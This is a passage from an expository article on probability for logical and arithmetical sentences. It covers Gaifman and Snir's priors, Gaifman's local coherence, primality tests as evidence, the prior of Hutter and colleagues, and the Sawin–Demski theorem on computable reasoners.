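Gaifman and Snir strengthened Putnam's result. A program that can only approximate a probability may never determine whether it is above or below 1/2, so they allow a small margin. For a fixed whole number k, their construction approximates the probability of heads on the next toss to within 1/(2k). If the approximation is below 1/2 + 1/(2k), it chooses heads, whose true probability is then at most 1/2 + 1/k. Otherwise it chooses tails, whose true probability is then at most 1/2. With k = 4, every chosen result has probability at most 3/4 given the earlier results. The first 20 together have probability at most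 0.75^20, about 0.003, and by the Gaifman condition the hypothesis that all the tosses follow the construction has probability 0.

If the prior is computable, so is the sequence. The hypothesis that the tosses follow it is then a Π1 sentence, and a short program could print the whole sequence. But after watching a million tosses match the program's output, a person with that prior will still give the program's next output a probability of at most 3/4.

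A person with a computable prior can still learn to predict many sequences. Gaifman and Snir show that if a single program can generate all the sequences on some list, then some computable prior gives each of them a positive probability. The diagonal argument shows only that no such list contains every computable sequence. Belot, who credits Putnam with starting the study of computable prediction, adds in *Mechanical Turkeys* that whenever some computable method can learn to predict every sequence in a class, a person with a suitable computable prior can too. But this person will not in general become highly confident of the predictions.

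If the language has empirical predicates but no empirical function symbols, there is a limit-computable prior that gives every consistent Π1 sentence a positive probability. The construction starts with a separate prior for each consistent Π1 sentence X, which assigns probabilities to the tosses in order. If X and the results so far leave only one possibility for the next toss, that possibility gets probability 1. Otherwise the probability is split evenly. The resulting prior gives X probability 1. Averaging these priors with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives a single prior that assigns every consistent Π1 sentence a positive probability. The only step a program cannot carry out is checking whether a result is consistent with X. However, any inconsistency shows up in finitely many instances of X, so a program can start with the answer "consistent" and change it if it finds an inconsistency.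 The averaged prior is therefore limit-computable, and by the diagonal argument no computable prior gives every consistent Π1 sentence a positive probability.

Two further theorems extend the comparison to the whole arithmetical hierarchy. For any definable prior, another prior of the same complexity gives probability 1 to a sentence, the diagonal hypothesis, to which the first gives 0. Averaging the two produces a prior of the same complexity that is less dogmatic than the first, so no level of complexity contains a least dogmatic prior.

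One level up, however, some prior gives probability 0 only where every prior of the lower level does. For example, some weighted average of all the computable priors is limit-computable and gives positive probability wherever at least one of them does. A limit-computable procedure can list all the computable priors, but no program can, because their average would then be a computable prior that some other computable prior could outdo in the way just described.

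In their 1982 paper, Gaifman and Snir conclude that "nondogmatism is bought at the price of higher complexity". They also suggest that this trade-off may matter more among computable priors, whose computational demands can be compared, but they leave the main questions about this open. Gaifman later argued that philosophers of probability had neglected the trade-off, and credited Putnam with discovering it.

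One consistent sentence remains out of reach at every level. It states that H is a truth predicate for arithmetic, or in terms of tosses, that toss n lands heads exactly when n is the code number of a true arithmetical sentence. A single sentence can express this by following Tarski's definition of truth:

- H holds only of code numbers of sentences.
- For simple equations such as "2 + 3 = 5", H agrees with the calculation.
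- H holds of a negation exactly when it does not hold of the sentence negated.
- H holds of a conjunction exactly when it holds of both parts.
- H holds of "for every x, A(x)" exactly when it holds of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on.

Together these clauses form a Π2 sentence, T, which is true in some world because the tosses could fall that way. Suppose a definable prior gave T a positive probability. In every world where T is true, H(x) holds if x is the code number of a true arithmetical sentence and fails if x is the code number of a false one. So "T and H(x)" has the same positive probability as T in the first case and probability 0 in the second. The sentences "T and H(x)" all have the same quantifier structure, so their probabilities are definable. We could then define arithmetical truth as "the probability of 'T and H(x)' is positive", which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. Every definable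 prior therefore gives T probability 0. If the language has an empirical function symbol, even a Π1 sentence can be true in some world and get probability 0 from every definable prior, because the function can also supply a counterexample to each false generalisation. This is why the result about consistent Π1 sentences excludes function symbols.

### Putnam's two conditions and the place of arithmetic

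Mercier and colleagues judge the theory by the two conditions they take from Putnam. Its language must be able to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities must be accessible, ideally computable. They argue that Gaifman and Snir meet the second condition only by giving up the first. Elementary empirical sentences contain numerals but no other arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues say that if a prior counts as definable because its values on these sentences are definable, then definable priors represent degrees of belief only about non-arithmetical matters, and there was little point in including arithmetic in the language.

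This goes too far, because a definable prior also has definable probabilities for quantified hypotheses of any fixed complexity. These include many that need arithmetic to state, such as the hypothesis that the proportion of heads approaches one half. Mercier and colleagues consider extending definability this way to one level of complexity at a time, but reject the idea because computable priors would then cover only sentences whose quantifiers range over finitely many numbers. Their objection is fair if the aim is to build a machine, because the machine would have to solve an unsolved arithmetical problem before it could compare two hypotheses that both depend on it.

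Gaifman and Snir wanted a mathematical model of someone who learns about the world by conditioning, and they claimed only that this view of learning is mathematically tenable. Their theory allows uncertainty only about the empirical predicates, much as statisticians who estimate a coin's bias do not normally assign probabilities to the arithmetic they use. It answers questions about learning that could not arise in the 1964 theory for arithmetic alone, where every probability was 0 or 1. It does not help Savage's bettor, because the prior already gives the correct digit of π probability 1.

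We could try to bring doubt about arithmetic into the theory by treating "true" as an empirical predicate H. Let B be the sentence "PA is consistent" and b its code number, so that H(b) says that B is true. Every definable prior gives probability 0 to H satisfying all of Tarski's clauses, and H(b) would hold in any world where H did satisfy them. A weaker requirement is that H hold of every theorem of PA, of exactly one of each sentence and its negation, and of a conjunction exactly when it holds of both parts. This is a consistent Π1 sentence, so the construction above yields a limit-computable prior that gives it probability 1. The probabilities this prior gives to H(x), for each code number x, form a coherent assignment over PA, and H(b) has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. But H now stands for membership in some complete theory that extends PA, and that theory may be false of the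 ordinary natural numbers. The prior also gives probability 1 to H holding of "2^400 − 593 is prime", whether or not anyone has done the calculation, because that sentence is a theorem of PA.

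## Gaifman's 2004 proposal: coherence within a limited set of sentences

Both of Gaifman's earlier theories give sentence A, "2^400 − 593 is prime", probability 1 before anyone has done the calculation. In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), he considered people like Savage's bettor, who must name a price for a bet on a mathematical claim without time to work it out. Gaifman kept the probability axioms but applied them only within a finite set of sentences chosen to suit the problem, and a proof counts only if all its lines belong to that set.

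### Two simpler ways to weaken the axioms

Hacking had already answered Savage in 1967, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, by replacing logical possibility with "personal possibility". A claim is personally possible for someone who does not know that it is false. For people who have not noticed that X implies Y, "X without Y" is personally possible, so they may give X a higher probability than Y.

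Hacking set no minimum for what people have to notice. Someone could be certain of X, certain that X implies Y, and still give Y probability 1/2 because they have not drawn the inference. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, object that such a person shows no sign of logical competence. They cite Ellery Eells's complaint that, on Hacking's view, people count as rational if they don't notice their incoherence, however obvious it is. The values Hacking allows can violate the probability axioms, so we cannot rely on them to calculate one value from others.

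Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, defends Hacking's idea. Under the Dutch book argument, a set of bets is irrational if it loses in every possible world, and Pettigrew holds that the relevant worlds are those the bettor has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. His example is a first-year logic student who starts a truth table for Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p). The formula is true in all four rows, but until the student has filled them in, it isn't irrational to be less than certain of it. This explains why Savage's bettor may offer one in ten on a digit of π, but the theory takes as given how much a competent reasoner should have ruled out.

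A natural compromise is to require a reasoner's probabilities to respect only implications with short proofs. Suppose "X implies Y" counts only if PA proves it in at most 1,000 lines. The proof that X implies Y might take 700 lines and the proof that Y implies Z another 700, with no proof that X implies Z within the limit. Implication is then no longer transitive. The probabilities must still satisfy P(X) ≤ P(Y) ≤ P(Z), so the reasoner has to respect the long implication anyway. Equivalence also stops being transitive, so we can no longer sort sentences into groups of equivalents and give each group one probability.

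### Local proofs

Gaifman limits which sentences may appear in a proof. We first choose a finite set of sentences. A local proof is a proof all of whose lines belong to this set, including any axioms it uses. The probabilities then have to meet local versions of the usual requirements:

- A sentence with a local proof has probability 1.
- If X locally implies Y, then P(X) ≤ P(Y).
- If the set contains both X and not-X, their probabilities add up to 1.
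- If the set contains X, Y and "X or Y", and X and Y locally exclude each other, then P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y).

Gaifman defines local implication by chains. X locally implies Z if a series of sentences in the set leads from X to Z and the set contains a proof that each sentence in the series implies the next. This relation is transitive because joining two chains gives another chain. Requiring a single local proof of "if X then Z" would not guarantee transitivity. The set may contain proofs of "if X then Y" and "if Y then Z" but not the sentence "if X then Z", and then no local proof can end with that sentence.

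Sentences that locally imply each other have the same probability, and we can treat them as a single item. These items form a local Boolean algebra, a structure in which "and", "or" and "not" obey their usual laws. The algebra for all of PA merges any two sentences that PA proves equivalent. The local algebra merges fewer, because many of those equivalence proofs use lines that are not in the set.

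A small example uses the number in sentence A, which we can call n. Let D be "no number greater than 1 and less than n divides n", which amounts to saying that n is prime. Let E be the instance of D for 7, which amounts to "7 does not divide n". The set contains five sentences:

1. D
2. not-D
3. E
4. not-E
5. if D then E

The fifth is a logical axiom, since a general statement implies its instances. It therefore has a one-line local proof and probability 1, so P(D) can be at most P(E). The set contains no proof of D or E, and no chain from E back to D. A reasoner who has not even noticed that n is odd can give D probability 1/277, the frequency of primes near 2^400, and E probability 6/7. But n is prime, so PA proves both sentences and therefore proves that they are equivalent. Every coherent assignment over PA gives them both probability 1.

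Now suppose the reasoner divides n by 7 and finds a remainder of 4. Adding the lines of this calculation to the set gives E a local proof. Gaifman's rule is to condition the old probabilities on whatever has become provable. Since D implies E, "D and E" is as probable as D, so the new probability of D is (1/277)/(6/7), or about 1/237. The reasoner has learned a theorem by ordinary conditioning, which a coherent assignment over PA does not allow.

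In a set with gaps, some combinations of sentences have no probability, such as "D or not-E" in the example. Gaifman's second version closes the set under the connectives, so that it contains every sentence we can build from its basic sentences with "and", "or" and "not". D and E could in principle be true or false in four combinations, but "D true, E false" contradicts the fifth sentence. The other three have these probabilities:

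| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| D and E both true | 1/277 |
| E true, D false | 6/7 − 1/277, about 0.854 |
| both false | 1/7 |

The probability of any combination of D and E is the sum of the probabilities of the cases in which it holds. "If E then D" fails only in the second case, so its probability is about 0.146, although PA proves it.

The second version requires more logical knowledge than the first because it assigns probability 1 to every tautology, meaning every sentence whose truth follows from the connectives alone. Pettigrew's student must be certain of Peirce's law before drawing up its truth table. In the first version, the student may doubt the law as long as no proof of it has all its lines in the set. With 50 basic sentences there are up to 2^50 combinations of truth and falsity, about 10^15, and no known method of identifying tautologies always avoids checking a large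 share of them.

### How Garber treated entailment

The second version resembles a proposal that Garber made in 1983 in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, which addressed a puzzle the philosopher Clark Glymour had raised about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that his field equations explained it. This raised confidence in the equations. But the anomaly already had probability 1, and conditioning on something certain changes nothing. Garber replied that Einstein had learned something else, that his theory implied the anomaly. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known this as soon as the theory was formulated.

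To represent such discoveries, Garber argued for "local Bayesianism". He thought we should treat probability theory as a pocket calculator, into which we enter only the sentences that matter to the problem, rather than as a design for a robot that reasons about all of science in one ideal language. These sentences may include "h entails e", where h is a hypothesis and e is some evidence. We enter this as an atomic sentence, with no internal structure that the probability axioms could act on. Its probability can therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1, even if h does entail e.

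Garber added one requirement to make these sentences behave somewhat like claims about entailment. The probability that h, e and "h entails e" are all true must equal the probability that h and "h entails e" are both true, so anyone who became certain of h and of the entailment would also be certain of e. He proved that someone who meets this requirement can still doubt practically every entailment, and that discovering one can raise the probability of a hypothesis even when the evidence is already known. In his numerical example, e is certain, h and "h entails e" each have probability 0.4, and the probability that both are true is 0.3. Discovering the entailment raises the probability of h from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

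Garber left open the historical question of whether this happened in Einstein's case. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, denies that approaches of this kind can solve the problem of old evidence, and argues that the standard theory already has a simple solution.

Garber's method would have someone who is unsure about sentence A add the sentence "PA entails A". If the axioms of PA are certain, learning it raises the probability of A to 1. But the new sentence has hardly any connection with the work of finding a proof. Garber acknowledged that his requirement does not guarantee that "entails" stands for a kind of implication. It allows someone to be certain that X entails Y and that Y entails Z while doubting that X entails Z. Gaifman uses only the sentences of arithmetic itself, with no extra sentences about entailment. Sentence A becomes certain when his set contains every line of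 a proof of it.

Garber also kept every tautology of the local language at probability 1. Eells objected that even a small language contains tautologies too complicated for anyone to recognise, and the objection applies equally to Gaifman's second version. Skipper and Bjerring add that people fall short of omniscience because they have limited resources for reasoning, however small their language. Gaifman's first version partly answers this point, because leaving lines out of the set can represent reasoning that nobody has done.

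### Sentence A after ten tests

Gaifman mainly applies his proposal to random primality tests of the kind Rabin described. A random draw never yields a sign that n is composite if n is prime, and fails to yield one with probability at most 1/4 if n is composite.

Suppose that ten independent draws all fail to find a sign of compositeness. This result has probability 1 if A is true and at most 1/4^10 if A is false. The likelihood ratio, the first of these divided by the second, is at least 4^10 = 1,048,576. If A starts with a probability of about 1/1000, which is cautious for a number of this size, then the odds on A start at 1 to 999. By Bayes' theorem,

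odds on A after the tests ≥ (1/999) × 4^10 ≈ 1,050 to 1.

The probability of A is now above 1 − 2^−10, or about 0.999. With 50 draws, the likelihood ratio is at least 2^100, which raises the probability of A above 1 − 2^−90.

We cannot do this calculation with a coherent assignment over PA, because A would have started at probability 1. In the local version, we have to choose a set that does not settle A, so every proof of A must have at least one line outside the set. The set can contain A, not-A, the axioms of arithmetic, the general definition of a prime, the reports of the ten draws and the calculations that went with them. It can also contain the theorem that, for any composite number, at most a quarter of the possible draws fail to show that it is composite.

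The lines to leave out are instances of general laws. Suppose the set contains a law of the form "for every x, F(x)". To apply it to n, a proof needs the line "if F(x) holds for every x, then F(n)", or another line that allows the same step. Without such a line, the law has no consequences for n. The set can therefore contain a complete theory of prime numbers and still leave undecided whether n is prime. It also lacks most of the sentences "2 does not divide n", "3 does not divide n" and so on that trial division would need.

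The reasoner has not found the lines that would prove A, so the set leaves them out even though they would fit easily. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short proof of its primality, so a set with a few thousand extra lines could prove A.

### What 4^−k measures

A composite number passes k tests with probability at most 4^−k. The probability that a number which has passed k tests is composite also depends on how common primes are among the numbers we test.

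A composite number passes all five of five draws with probability at most 1/1,024. If only one candidate in a thousand is prime, a million candidates include about 1,000 primes, all of which pass, and up to about 976 composites that also pass, so nearly half of the numbers that pass could be composite. With a prior of 1/1,000, the guaranteed probability of A after five draws is therefore about 0.51, whereas the mistaken reading would give 0.999.

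After 50 draws the two readings are 2^−100 and about 2^−90. They differ by a factor of about a thousand, the ratio of composites to primes in the prior, though no practical decision depends on the difference. Rabin would not have called either figure the probability that a particular number is composite. Such a probability needs a prior for A and a set of sentences within which A is undecided, and Gaifman's theory supplies both.

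### Stones and numbers

Gaifman compares numbers with stones to explain why a calculation that has not been done should count as a source of uncertainty, like a coin that has not been seen. Suppose a dealer has a stone from a batch in which one in a thousand is valuable. A conclusive test would cost more than the stone is worth. A cheap test always passes valuable stones and passes worthless ones at most a quarter of the time. If the stone passes ten independent rounds of the cheap test, the dealer should be more than 99.9 per cent sure that it is valuable.

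Whether the stone was valuable and whether n was prime were both settled all along. In both cases, someone could find out for certain, but only by spending resources. A laboratory analysis takes equipment and paid labor, and a long computation takes machines and time. Someone deciding whether to buy faces the same problem either way, so Gaifman sees no reason to allow probabilities for one and forbid them for the other.

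The two cases may differ, since the laboratory would give the dealer new information, while the truth about n already follows from what the mathematician knows. Schwarz draws a similar distinction in *Logical omniscience*. A chess player who allows a checkmate in two moves knows every rule and sees where every piece is, but fails to put this information together. Schwarz concludes that the problem is access to information, and that assigning probabilities to impossible situations doesn't help much. The distinction matters for a theory of how minds work, but less to the bettor, who needs a price now and will lose the same amount from a bad one whichever kind of ignorance caused it.

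Gaifman also argues that all perspectives are local, meaning that people assign probabilities within a context in which they take some things for granted and ignore others, and that this context changes with the question. For example, a statistician estimating a coin's bias ignores the possibility that somebody will steal the coin halfway through. On this view, the limited set in the primality example is an ordinary feature of reasoning, not a makeshift for people with limited mathematical ability. Garber similarly doubted that a single language could suit all of science.

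Shifts in perspective can expose a person to a sure loss. Someone who prices A at 1/277 in one context and, after ten tests, at 0.999 in another has changed their mind in light of evidence, which is harmless. But if they used both prices at once, another person could buy tickets on A from them at the low price and sell them back at the high one. Gaifman's conditions do not rule this out, because they require consistency only within a single set of sentences. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, build such shifts into a decision theory. They represent one state of mind by a family of probability assignments, each tied to a condition under which the person uses it to choose. As the person's attention moves, further batches of obvious logical information become available.

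### Which sentences belong in the set

Gaifman's conditions apply only after someone has chosen a set of sentences, and the theory has no rule for choosing it. A sentence A has probability 1 if the set contains a proof of A, and can have almost any probability otherwise. A lazy reasoner and a busy one could use the same small set, and the same conditions would apply to both, although perhaps the lazy one should have done the calculation.

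The argument about effort suggests adding lines when they are likely to be worth it. But to estimate this, the reasoner needs probabilities for what the extra calculation will show, and these depend on another set of sentences that somebody has to choose. Savage suspected that a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking would end in paradox, though he could not prove it. Pettigrew faces the same question about personal possibility. He uses Good's theorem on the value of information to explain when we should criticise someone for failing to learn a logical fact.

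A second difficulty is that the reasoner must recognise every proof the set contains, because every sentence with a local proof has probability 1. In the first version, a computer can do this fairly easily. It marks the axioms in the set, then repeatedly marks every sentence in the set that follows from marked ones by a rule of proof, until it finds no more. This takes at most m rounds for a set of m sentences. A person can still miss a proof, for example if they receive the pages of a primality proof in a shuffled pile and consider each line separately. They have an opinion about every line, so all the lines belong to their set and A must have probability 1, but they may not see that the lines form a proof. The set has to represent both the sentences that people have opinions about and the reasoning they have completed, and these can differ.

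Sentences outside the set have no probability. If asked about one, the bettor must choose a larger set that includes it and extend the probabilities to that set. The conditions usually allow many extensions.

The conditions barely constrain sentence B, which states that PA is consistent. Suppose the set contains B, the sentence K, "no number below a million codes a proof of 0 = 1", and "if B then K". Then P(B) can be at most P(K), but a reasoner can still give B probability 0.

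Checking cases can still count as evidence here, although it cannot for a coherent assignment over PA. Suppose that B starts with probability 0.90 and K with 0.95. When the calculation establishes K, Gaifman's rule raises the probability of B to 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. But Gaifman's 2004 conditions do not require the probability of B to approach 1 as the reasoner checks more cases. The 1964 Gaifman condition did, but it relied on a limit over infinitely many instances, which a finite set cannot contain.

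Coherent assignments over PA never make sentence C, Goodstein's theorem, more probable than B. A local assignment can, for example by giving C probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, unless the set contains a proof that C implies B or a chain of implications from C to B. Adding more lines from PA to the set cannot establish either sentence, since PA proves neither. The local theory allows doubt about A by dropping the constraints that proofs outside the set would impose, so it constrains the sentences PA leaves open even less than full coherence does.

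### De Finetti's coherence as an alternative

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane also took up Savage's challenge, in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012). They use de Finetti's idea of coherence. For each sentence, a person names the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the sentence is true. The prices are coherent if no finite combination of trades at these prices is certain to lose money.

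De Finetti never required people to price every sentence, or to price "X and Y" because they had priced X and Y, so his theory already allows limited sets. Coherent prices for a limited set can always be extended to a sentence outside it, and they determine the range within which the new price must lie. If X costs 60 pence and Y costs 70, then "X and Y" must cost between 30 and 60 pence. Gaifman's theory gives no such range for "X and Y" if the set does not contain it.

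For a sentence of arithmetic, however, the range contains only one price. A is true in every possible state of affairs, so its only coherent price is £1, even for someone who has priced nothing else. Limiting the set of sentences does not change this, so Gaifman also limits the proofs, which allows A to have intermediate values.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane accept that Savage's bettor is incoherent and ask to what degree. They had earlier developed measures that compare a person's certain loss with the size of the bets. Someone who sells a £1 ticket on A for a tenth of a penny is certain to lose 99.9 pence. Someone who has run ten tests and charges 99.9 pence is certain to lose only a tenth of a penny. Both are incoherent, but the tests have made the second person much less so. Under this approach, everyone is held to the same standard of rationality, and partial progress still counts.

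But only someone who knows whether A is true can calculate these losses, so other bettors cannot use the measure to choose a price. A run of misleading tests on a composite number would increase their incoherence without their noticing. Gaifman's calculation uses only the prior and the test results, which the bettor has when naming the price.

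## The prior of Hutter and colleagues and the Sawin–Demski theorem

A reasoner who follows Gaifman's 2004 conditions can check case after case of a generalisation without ever coming close to certainty about it. The computer scientists Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther wanted a prior that rules this out. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* they construct one that is fully coherent, satisfies the Gaifman condition, and learns from instances as well as those conditions allow. Their prior cannot be computed, and soon afterwards Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a theorem that limits how much of this a computable reasoner could achieve.

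### What the prior has to do

Hutter and colleagues start from a practical question. If a few sentences have been given probabilities, some certain and others not, what probabilities should the rest have? The answer must agree with the given probabilities and reduce to ordinary deduction when these are all 0 or 1. It should also allow learning by conditioning, and in particular let observed instances confirm a universal hypothesis.

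Hutter and colleagues use higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals. In this logic, "for every x, A(x)" abbreviates the statement that A is the same function as the one that gives "true" for every argument. They therefore state the Gaifman condition for functions. The probability that two functions r and s are the same must be the greatest lower bound, over all finite lists of arguments that the language can name, of the probability that r and s agree on the whole list. This is equivalent to the usual condition on "for every x".

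Hutter and colleagues call a model separating if any two nameable functions that differ also differ at some nameable argument. In these models every true existential sentence has a named witness, and a prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition gives the set of them probability 1.

Hutter and colleagues trace their next requirement, open-mindedness, to the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot. Cournot's principle is that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen, so we should give positive probability to whatever is possible. The strongest version would give positive probability to every sentence that has a model, but this can conflict with the Gaifman condition. Suppose the language has one name, a, and one predicate, "red". The sentence "a is red, but something is not red" holds in a model with two individuals. But the thing that is not red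 has no name, so under the Gaifman condition the sentence has the same probability as "a is red and a is not red", which is 0. They therefore require positive probability only for sentences that have a separating model.

### Construction and confirmation

We can construct a prior that meets both conditions by listing all the sentences that have a separating model and choosing one such model for each. We give the i-th model weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it holds. Every sentence on the list has positive probability because it holds in the model chosen for it, and the Gaifman condition holds because all the chosen models are separating.

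Now suppose that A(0), A(1), ..., A(n) have all turned out true. Since the generalisation implies its instances, conditioning gives

P(∀x A(x) | A(0) and ... and A(n)) = P(∀x A(x)) / P(A(0) and ... and A(n)).

This ratio tends to 1 if the generalisation has positive prior probability and the denominator falls to that probability in the limit. The Gaifman condition guarantees this limit. Hutter and colleagues prove that a prior can confirm every universal hypothesis that has a separating model if and only if it meets both of their conditions.

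Each condition excludes a different failure. A prior that treats the colours of ravens as independent tosses of a fair coin satisfies the Gaifman condition but gives "all ravens are black" probability 0. Even after a million black ravens, it gives probability 1/2 to the next one being black. Hutter and colleagues conclude that a prior has to account for quantified sentences even if we only want to predict the next raven. The mixture of a standard and a nonstandard model of PA gives sentence B, the consistency of PA, a positive probability r, but it violates the Gaifman condition because checking instances of B cannot raise r.

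When background knowledge is itself uncertain, Hutter and colleagues choose, from all the assignments that agree with it, the one closest to the prior. They measure closeness by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If all we know is that X has probability 0.8, this rule gives any other sentence Y the probability 0.8 × P(Y | X) + 0.2 × P(Y | not-X). If the background sentences are certain, as axioms are, the rule becomes ordinary conditioning.

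### Sentences A, B and C under the prior

Most of the theory works in any compact logic, so we can apply it to the first-order language of arithmetic. We cannot join PA's infinitely many axioms into one sentence, but it is enough to condition on the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory without induction. Three concern the successor function, including the axiom that 0 is not the successor of any number, and the other four are the usual rules for calculating sums and products. Their conjunction, Q, holds in the standard model, where every number has a numeral, so Q has positive prior probability.

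Before we condition on Q, sentence A, "2^400 − 593 is prime", has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. It is true in the standard model but false in a model with only one object, where all numerals name the same thing. This uncertainty is about what "plus" and "times" mean, so it does not represent the uncertainty of Savage's bettor. Once Q fixes those meanings, A is provable and has probability 1.

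Q also proves each instance of B and of C (Goodstein's theorem). Conditioning preserves the Gaifman condition, so B and C have probability 1 as well. Mercier and colleagues showed by induction that the Gaifman condition makes probability coincide with truth. Their induction needs only Q in place of PA, so probability coincides with truth here too. The true sentences include all the induction axioms of PA, so we don't need to add them.

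The prior is dogmatic by the standard for coherent assignments over PA, because it gives not-B probability 0 given Q even though not-B is consistent with PA.

In higher-order logic we can state induction as a single axiom about all properties. With that axiom, the theory can define truth for first-order arithmetic and prove that the axioms of PA are true, so it proves B. It also proves C, so coherence alone gives both sentences probability 1. The Gaifman condition then matters only for sentences that the stronger theory cannot prove, such as the one expressing that theory's consistency.

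These results depend on which objects have names. Hutter and colleagues omit from their logic the description operator, a common device that turns a property into a name for the one thing that has it. With this operator we could write a term d for "the smallest code of a proof of 0 = 1, or 0 if there is none". In a nonstandard model where B fails, d names a nonstandard element. The instance "d does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is equivalent to B, so a Gaifman condition that ranges over all terms no longer raises the probability of B above r. Hutter and colleagues note that if the operator were included, observed instances could no longer confirm universal hypotheses about the natural numbers, even in the limit.

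### Why no program can approximate it

We would need only the first 99 models on the list to find a probability under this prior to within 0.01, because the rest have a total weight of 1/100. But no program can work out which sentences have separating models. Hutter and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open the search for workable approximations.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that the prior "has no computable approximation" and credit the result to Sawin and Demski. The result also follows from Tarski's theorem, by much the same argument as for the 1964 probabilities. An arithmetical sentence X is true exactly when P(X and Q) is positive, so the prior is not definable in arithmetic and hence not limit-computable. This argument applies to every prior that satisfies the two conditions.

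### The Sawin–Demski theorem

A computable reasoner might still get the simplest generalisations right, such as Π1 sentences, whose instances a program can check one at a time. Gaifman inductivity requires that belief in a Π1 sentence approach 1 as the instances seen approach all instances. A program that runs forever eventually checks every instance, so it meets this requirement only if its probability for each true Π1 sentence tends to 1.

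The demand is easy to meet on its own. A program can give every Π1 sentence probability 1 and change this to 0 if it finds a counterexample. The difficulty comes with sentences with more quantifiers. Sawin and Demski wrote up their result in July 2013, after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and the institute released it in December 2014. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, if probabilities converge to 1 on true Π1 sentences and have "some plausible coherence properties", then some short true Π2 sentences must have arbitrarily low limiting probabilities.

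Two coherence properties are enough for a proof:

- The limiting probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.
- The limiting probability of a generalisation is never higher than that of any of its instances.

Suppose that a program produces a sequence of assignments P₁, P₂, P₃, … and that the probabilities of each sentence converge to a limit. Suppose also that these limits have the two properties and that every true Π1 sentence has limit 1.

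We first show that every false Π2 sentence has limit 0. If "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)" is false, then for some number k, no y satisfies R(k, y). So "for every y, not R(k, y)" is a true Π1 sentence and has limit 1. Its negation, "there is a y such that R(k, y)", has limit 0. The Π2 sentence implies this negation, so it also has limit 0.

Suppose that every true Π2 sentence had a limit of at least 1/1000. A second program could then read the probabilities and, at each stage, output "true" for a Π2 sentence if its current probability is above 1/2000 and "false" otherwise. Since every limit would be either 0 or at least 1/1000, the output for each Π2 sentence would eventually settle on the correct answer.

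No program can do this. With Gödel's coding, we can write a Π2 sentence S that refers to its own code number and states that, for every n, the program answers "false" about S at some stage after n. If the program's answers settle on "true", it answers "false" only finitely often, so S is false. If they settle on "false", S is true. The program is wrong either way, so some true Π2 sentence has a limit below 1/1000. The same argument works for any other positive bound.

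The probability of a similar sentence converges to exactly 0. Let G state that for all positive k and n there is an m > n with Pₘ(G) < 1/k. If G were false, its probability would stay at or above some fixed 1/k from some stage on. But the probability of a false Π2 sentence converges to 0, so G must be true. Its probability therefore falls below every positive bound, so the limit must be 0. Apart from some coding, G only has to describe the program that computes the probabilities, so it can be short if the program is short, in line with the abstract.

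The sentence G depends on the program, so the theorem does not imply that Goodstein's theorem or any other familiar Π2 sentence has probability tending to 0. A programmer who knows a proof of C can make the program give C probability 1, but the revised program has its own true sentence G whose probability tends to 0.

### Full coherence rules out Gaifman inductivity

The two properties used in the proof are much weaker than full coherence. The simple program for Π1 sentences satisfies both if it also gives every sentence of the form "for every x there is a y ..." probability 0 and the negation of each such sentence probability 1. This program assigns probability 1 to "every number is even or odd" but probability 0 to the equivalent sentence "for every x there is a y such that x is even or odd, and y = y."

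Garrabrant and colleagues make the stronger claim that no method of assigning probabilities can be at once computably approximable, fully coherent in the limit and Gaifman inductive. If this is right, a fully coherent reasoner with computably approximable beliefs cannot be certain of all Π1 truths, even if it disbelieves some Π2 truths.

We can prove this with another sentence about the reasoner's own beliefs. Suppose a program satisfies all three demands, and let it also display a verdict on each sentence X, starting with "low". The verdict changes to "high" when the probability of X rises above 2/3 and back to "low" when it falls below 1/3. Since the probability converges, it can move between 1/3 and 2/3 only finitely often, so the verdict eventually settles. If it settles on "high", the limiting probability of X is at least 1/3. If it settles on "low", the limit is at most 2/3.

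Let R be the Π2 sentence "for every n, the verdict on R is 'low' at some stage after n."

Suppose the verdict on R is "high" at every stage from s on. That statement is then a true Π1 sentence, so its probability converges to 1. It contradicts R, so by coherence the probability of R converges to 0. But if the final verdict is "high", the limit for R must be at least 1/3.

Suppose instead that the verdict is "low" from stage s on. Then "the verdict on R is 'low' at every stage from s on" is a true Π1 sentence with limit 1. It implies R, so by coherence R has limit 1. But if the final verdict is "low", the limit of R is at most 2/3. Both cases are impossible, so no such program exists.

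Unlike the earlier proof, the second case needs the rule that a sentence is at least as probable as anything that implies it. The simple program breaks this rule, which is how it can be certain of every true Π1 sentence. A fully coherent reasoner whose beliefs a program can approximate must remain less than certain of some true Π1 sentence, even in the limit. The same is true of logical inductors. The sentence need not be B, since the reasoner could adopt B as an axiom. The proof uses a sentence about the reasoner's own later verdicts.

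Mercier and colleagues use a construction that shows how badly such a reasoner can go wrong. It starts with the theorems of PA and goes through a list of all sentences, adding each one unless the sentences already included refute it, in which case it adds the negation. Every included sentence gets probability 1, and every other sentence gets 0. The result is coherent and limit-computable. But if not-B comes first on the list, it is included, because PA cannot refute it, and the assignment then gives probability 1 to the inconsistency of PA. Putting B first avoids this error. By the argument above, however, any order that a program can generate results in probability 1 for the negation of some true Π1 sentence.

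### Did Gaifman and Snir already have the result?

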